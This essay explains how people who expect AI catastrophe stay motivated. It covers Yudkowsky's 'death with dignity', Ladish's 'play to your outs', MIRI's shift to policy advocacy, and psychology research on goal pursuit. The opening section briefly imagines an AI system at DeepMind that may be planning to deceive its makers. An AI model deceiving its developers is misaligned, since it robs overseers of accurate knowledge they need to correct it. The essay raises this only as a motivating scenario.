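In his April 2022 essay on "death with dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that people should not hide how bad they think the odds are, even if they fear that pessimism will weaken a joint effort. If good people lied to keep spirits up, he argued, nobody could rely on what they said, and they would find it harder to work together if a real chance came. He wanted people to face terrible odds openly and keep working, and his essay started a long argument about how anyone could do that.

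### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky published the essay on 1 April, with a title announcing "death with dignity" as the new strategy of MIRI, the institute he co-founded and where Soares is president. He began by saying that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even put up much of a fight. He imagined a researcher at Google's AI company, DeepMind, whose tools suggest that a new system might be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask what they can do, and the researcher doesn't know. They carry on because the warning isn't certain, because competitors are close behind, and because nobody can do anything anyway if the gloomy prophecies are true. That last reason is fatalistic, and acting on it contributes to everyone's death in the story.

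Yudkowsky proposed that readers who found this picture paralysing stop setting their hearts on survival, which they probably wouldn't get, and aim instead to improve humanity's odds of it. He called such improvement "dignity" and measured it in bits of log odds. By this measure, a researcher who makes a useful warning slightly more likely has achieved something, even if managers ignore the warning. When an imaginary reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up wouldn't improve the odds.

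Motivational intensity theory gives some reason to think Yudkowsky's goal of improving the odds of survival could help, because a person who can't imagine preventing extinction may still be able to imagine improving the odds. Nobody has tested this on a goal like his.

Many readers couldn't tell how much of Yudkowsky's essay was serious. A colleague at MIRI posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, saying that only two parts were jokes. These were the title, which called an attitude a strategy, and the answer to the last question, which pretended that the whole essay was an April Fool. MIRI hadn't decided to give up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. They didn't all share Yudkowsky's estimate either. Of the five who had answered a survey about a year earlier, two put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 96 and 98 percent,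 but the other three said 66 or 70.

Yudkowsky admitted to "trying a little less hard, now". He wanted to save his hardest effort for when it would help most, but he also said that he had already earned a lot of dignity, so he was using a score he invented to keep people working as a reason to rest. This second reason is worse and sounds like moral licensing, because his next bit of dignity would be worth just as much to everyone else however many he had already earned.

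### Whether dignity is another way of trying to try

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* says people can escape paralysis by changing their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. Changing one's psychology would be ideal but is very hard. Changing one's beliefs means finding hope, but people who falsely convince themselves that survival is likely will go on to make bad predictions and silly plans. Yudkowsky changes the goal instead. The summary describes this as less risky but compares it to "trying to try", a habit he attacked in 2008.

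The comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky's new goal requires improving the odds, which takes more than having a plan. But nobody can measure the odds directly. If Nadia writes a well-argued report on the dam and files it with the town archive, she may feel dignified even though the reservoir is as full as before.

One defender of the essay thought that people can sense dignity more finely than probability. When every plan seems to have a 0 percent chance of success, they may still notice that one is more dignified than another and choose it. This works only if what feels dignified also tends to improve the odds. The defender recognized this and said that dignity had to mean acting sanely and caring about survival, rather than avoiding a fuss.

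### Playing to your outs

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky's essay bluntly refused to aim for dignity. Its writer felt that doing so was emotionally the same as giving up, and expected it to push people towards "ineffective doomerism". The essay motivated other readers. One said that it, together with a report on how hard the alignment problem was, had finally convinced them to work on the problem, because they could no longer assume that experts would save the world.

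Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument but objected to the slogan. "Dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who choose to end their lives, and it made Ladish think of someone peaceful who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safe, so they should work out which cards could still win them the game, called their outs, and play so that they will win if one of those cards turns up. The player knows they will probably lose but keeps trying to win until the game is over.

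Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. He warned readers not to bet everything on one clever scheme, and admitted he didn't know of any outs himself. He was working on things an out might require, while hoping somebody would find one. Followers of the two men might therefore do the same research, but Ladish and Yudkowsky disagree about which description of the strategy would get more people to do it.

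Ladish had one piece of evidence on that question. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. This supports the worry that one person's pessimism can reduce other people's effort, but it is a second-hand report about one unnamed person. Ladish said he was unsure how large the effect was, or whether his own slogan would help people less like him.

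The main objection to his advice came from a reader, Joe Collman. In a card game, players can often list their outs, but nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive. People who play to the outs they know may ruin others they never noticed. Collman suggested that anyone adopting the slogan should first imagine someone screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" at them until they feel it in their bones.

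Suppose Nadia thinks she has a 4 percent chance of winning over the councillor who owns the orchard, and could raise it to 6 percent by shaming her in the local newspaper. There is also a 6 percent chance that the council will lower the water for some reason Nadia hasn't thought of, and a public row would halve that chance. Shaming the councillor would then cut the total chance from about 10 percent to about 9, but Nadia would think she had raised it from 4 to 6.

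Another reader noted that a player who is about to lose a game risks nothing by making a reckless move, because one defeat is as bad as another. Outside a game, a drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 2 percentage points might be worth a lot of suffering, but one that improves them by 0.02 points might not, even if it is the best out anyone has. Others worried that 100 people playing to their own outs would interfere with each other, and that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem.

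Ladish agreed that the last worry was legitimate. He replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That isn't very comforting, since the cult still killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. His better reply was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. Despair and recklessness are both real dangers, and which slogan does more good depends on which one a reader is closer to.

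### What MIRI did next

In December 2020 Soares wrote that a research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it decided to work first for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and to use public communication to support that. It would continue technical research as a lower priority.

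MIRI said it changed its plan mainly because it had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had reacted better than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still thought its new plan was very unlikely to work, but every other plan it knew of looked even worse.

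In 2022 Yudkowsky told readers to be ready for a hopeful surprise without guessing its source. In the same essay he predicted that nobody would listen to people who understood the danger, and that if two companies did listen, a third would destroy the world about a year later. The public and politicians, from whom he had expected almost nothing, provided the surprise. This supports Collman's objection, because if Yudkowsky had listed outs in April 2022, he would probably have omitted the one his institute chose a year later.

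In 2024, MIRI said it wanted major governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and in the meantime to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut it down later. MIRI planned to speak bluntly, since plenty of other organisations were already making a milder case, and to leave protests to groups that were better at them.

A critic replied that the chance of extinction from AI was probably below 20 percent, and that MIRI's arguments were informal and yielded few predictions anyone could check before the disaster. The critic thought it was premature to shut down a whole field on that basis. This objection has more force against the new plan than it would have had against the old one, because if MIRI gets its halt and is wrong about the danger, everybody loses whatever good the technology would have done, whereas being wrong about the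 theory of alignment would have wasted some researchers' time.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In an appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2025) said that the default outcome was lethal but "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody had built a superintelligence yet. It was spending about $7.1 million a year and still supported a little technical research alongside its communications and policy teams. Members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI acknowledged that it didn't know how much action would follow.

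MIRI kept up the campaign in 2026. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) introduced a news service that MIRI staff write seven days a week. It also covers everyday subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those will stay for the argument about extinction. MIRI had also published a sample treaty and asked supporters to contact their political representatives. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". By that autumn, MIRI could point to heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees who had called for a potential slowdown. These people were at least listening, which is more than Yudkowsky expected in 2022, but a call for a slowdown falls far short of a worldwide halt.

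### Giving up or changing the plan

MIRI mostly gave up on solving the technical problem before somebody builds a superintelligence, but it kept working on the threat. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* ("If I'm right, there will be no survivors", 2026), an interview with Soares, describes the book as marking his abandonment of the technical route. Soares now wants the United States and China to track advanced AI chips as closely as the material for nuclear weapons. He told Exame that the first word of the book's title is "if", and that nobody has to build a superintelligence.

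It is harder to judge whether the new work is a serious attempt. MIRI dropped a failing plan and gave reasons for choosing the next one. But it had made communication a priority in 2023, and in December 2025 it still said it needed to hire someone to measure which messages were working. When a potential donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how it could tell, an employee gave the personal opinion that the book "feels like a slam dunk". The employee acknowledged that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but could offer little to help an outsider judge the next project.

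The Harvard poll was a good start, since Soares helped to find out whether his talk had changed anyone's mind. A stricter test would be to say in advance what governments will have done by a given date if the campaign is working, and what MIRI would change if they haven't.

Some people think the change of plan did harm. One commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. A MIRI staff member dissented more mildly, arguing that the institute was best at research and could do more good by helping to write safety standards. Nobody has measured how many researchers MIRI's pessimism has discouraged or recruited, so it is unclear whether the commenter was right.

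### Separating the mood from the work

Several other proposals keep both the goal and the estimate but try to stop the estimate from controlling how a person feels. In 2015, Soares told people to detach their "grim-o-meter", meaning that they shouldn't let their mood follow the state of the world. He reasoned that a person who is as grim as the world deserves will be grim all the time, which won't help them improve it. Ladish says that he has detached his, and that thinking about how good the future could be helps him get up in the morning.

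*Being at Peace with Doom* (2023), the essay that prompted the 2023 comment, likewise suggests that people can expect the worst, feel calm, and still work hard to prevent it. The parent in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) is both sad and determined, so people can work while they grieve.

One commenter on Ladish's essay said that going through a period of mourning and acceptance had been important, but that it wasn't the right mood for getting through tasks hour by hour. Another thought that people should grieve early, while very capable AI still seemed some way off, so that they wouldn't panic for the first time when it arrived and clear thinking mattered most. *Communications in Hard Mode*, by a writer at MIRI, suggests that human connection can make hard feelings bearable and so free people to work on the problem causing them.

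Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI, thinks the danger is serious, but in 2023 he told worried readers to keep living mostly normal lives. He advised them to have children if they want them, save most of what they otherwise would, and avoid choices that would ruin them if the world carried on. People who abandon their ordinary lives may also be of little use in preventing a catastrophe.

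Soares doesn't follow this advice about money. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has stopped paying into his retirement account and thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. By itself, an even chance of not living to spend the money would halve the value of saving it. That is a reason to save less, but not necessarily to stop, since he will want a pension if his campaign succeeds. He hasn't given up on the campaign, though. He doesn't consider extinction inevitable, and Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* quotes him as saying, "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality."

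The proposals differ in what they ask a worried person to change:

| Proposal | What the person changes | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Death with dignity (Yudkowsky) | The goal, from survival to better odds | They settle for feeling dignified |
| Hope | The belief that nothing they do could work | False hope leads to bad plans |
| Play to your outs (Ladish) | Where they look, from likely defeat to possible wins | They spoil chances they hadn't noticed |
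| Detach the grim-o-meter (Soares), *Being at Peace with Doom* | How closely mood follows the estimate | They grow calm and stop caring |
| Keep a normal life (Mowshowitz) | How much of their life depends on the estimate | Normal life takes up all their time |

The evidence for all of these is mostly testimony. People report that a phrase or habit helped them, usually soon after they adopted it, and readers who found it useless have less reason to write in. Some evidence even favors being less calm, since fear appeals increase action a little on average and more anxious people tend to do slightly more about the climate. Someone who detached their feelings completely might lose part of their reason for working. The MIRI colleague who clarified Yudkowsky's essay advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked. That is reasonable as long as they judge by what they got done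 as well as how they felt.

### Methods that researchers have tested

Psychologists have tested a few methods of getting people to pursue goals, though none of them on people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

**Mental contrasting with implementation intentions** combines an exercise by the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen with a kind of plan that her colleague Peter Gollwitzer studied. Nadia might use it like this:

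1. She picks a wish that she could fulfil, such as finding out what the orchard owner wants.
2. She imagines the best result, which is a price she can take to the council.
3. She looks for the main obstacle in herself. She hates phoning strangers and keeps putting it off.
4. She makes an if-then plan: "If I have finished washing up on Tuesday, then I will ring her."

In 2021, Guoxia Wang, Yi Wang and Xiaosong Gai pooled 21 studies of this method, covering 15,907 participants with goals such as studying or exercising more. The average effect was g = 0.34 (g is nearly the same measure as d), so the average person who used the method did better than about 63 percent of those who didn't. The method worked better when an experimenter guided people through it (g = 0.47) than when they followed written instructions (g = 0.28). The researchers warned that the true effects might be smaller, because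 studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

The benefits of planning exercises may not last through longer projects. In 2020, René Kizilcec and colleagues reported on a trial of several short exercises, some of them for planning, with about a quarter of a million students on online courses. The planning exercises increased activity in the first few weeks but didn't increase the share of students who finished. Work on catastrophic risks takes years and has no syllabus, so a small early boost might easily fade too.

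In Oettingen's experiments, mental contrasting made people more committed to a goal if they expected to succeed, but less committed if they didn't. Someone who expects extinction and applies it to the goal "humanity survives AI" might give up faster. The technique is much better suited to a step they could plausibly complete this month. Turning Yudkowsky's advice into a definite task has a similar advantage, because a researcher may be confident of finishing an experiment without being confident that humanity will survive.

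**Messages that raise efficacy** have better support, at least in health. In 2016, Paschal Sheeran and colleagues pooled 204 experimental tests of changing people's attitudes, their sense of what others do or approve of, or their self-efficacy. Raising self-efficacy improved intentions by d = 0.51 and behaviour by d = 0.47. Both effects are large for this kind of research and larger than the average for fear appeals. However, the analysis included only studies in which the message or training had succeeded in changing the belief, so the figures estimate the effect of feeling more capable, not how often attempts to produce that feeling succeed.

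The situations in these studies differ greatly from AI risk. Quitting smoking makes a person safer, but writing to a politician may not, so raising self-efficacy could increase token effort. An honest message would have to show that the action itself works, which campaigners against AI risk can seldom do yet. They can more easily show that an action achieved a first step, such as ten letters leading to a meeting with a member of Congress.

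Researchers have also studied the benefits of **letting go of unattainable goals**. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues found in 2003 that people who said they could easily give up goals they couldn't reach tended to report better wellbeing, and so did people who could easily find new ones. One of their studies included parents of children with cancer, who often have to drop career or family plans. In 2020, Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath pooled 31 samples and found that quality of life had a correlation of only 0.08 with the ability to let go and 0.19 with the ability to take up new goals. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for letting go has about a 52 or 53 percent chance of also being in the top half for quality of life. For taking up new goals, the chance is about 56 percent.

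These associations are small, and may partly arise because happier people find it easier to change direction. Still, they suggest that quitting does people more good when they have something to move on to. MIRI had a new campaign to take up when it stopped relying on technical research, but someone who leaves AI safety in despair may have nothing to replace it.

Preventing a catastrophe also isn't known to be impossible. A parent who gives up a career to look after a sick child usually knows they can't do both, but a researcher who gives up on AI risk is acting on an estimate that could be badly wrong. And the studies measure the wellbeing of the person who lets go. By that measure, the colleague who left the field to play video games is a success if he is happier now, even if the project he abandoned would have made everyone else safer.
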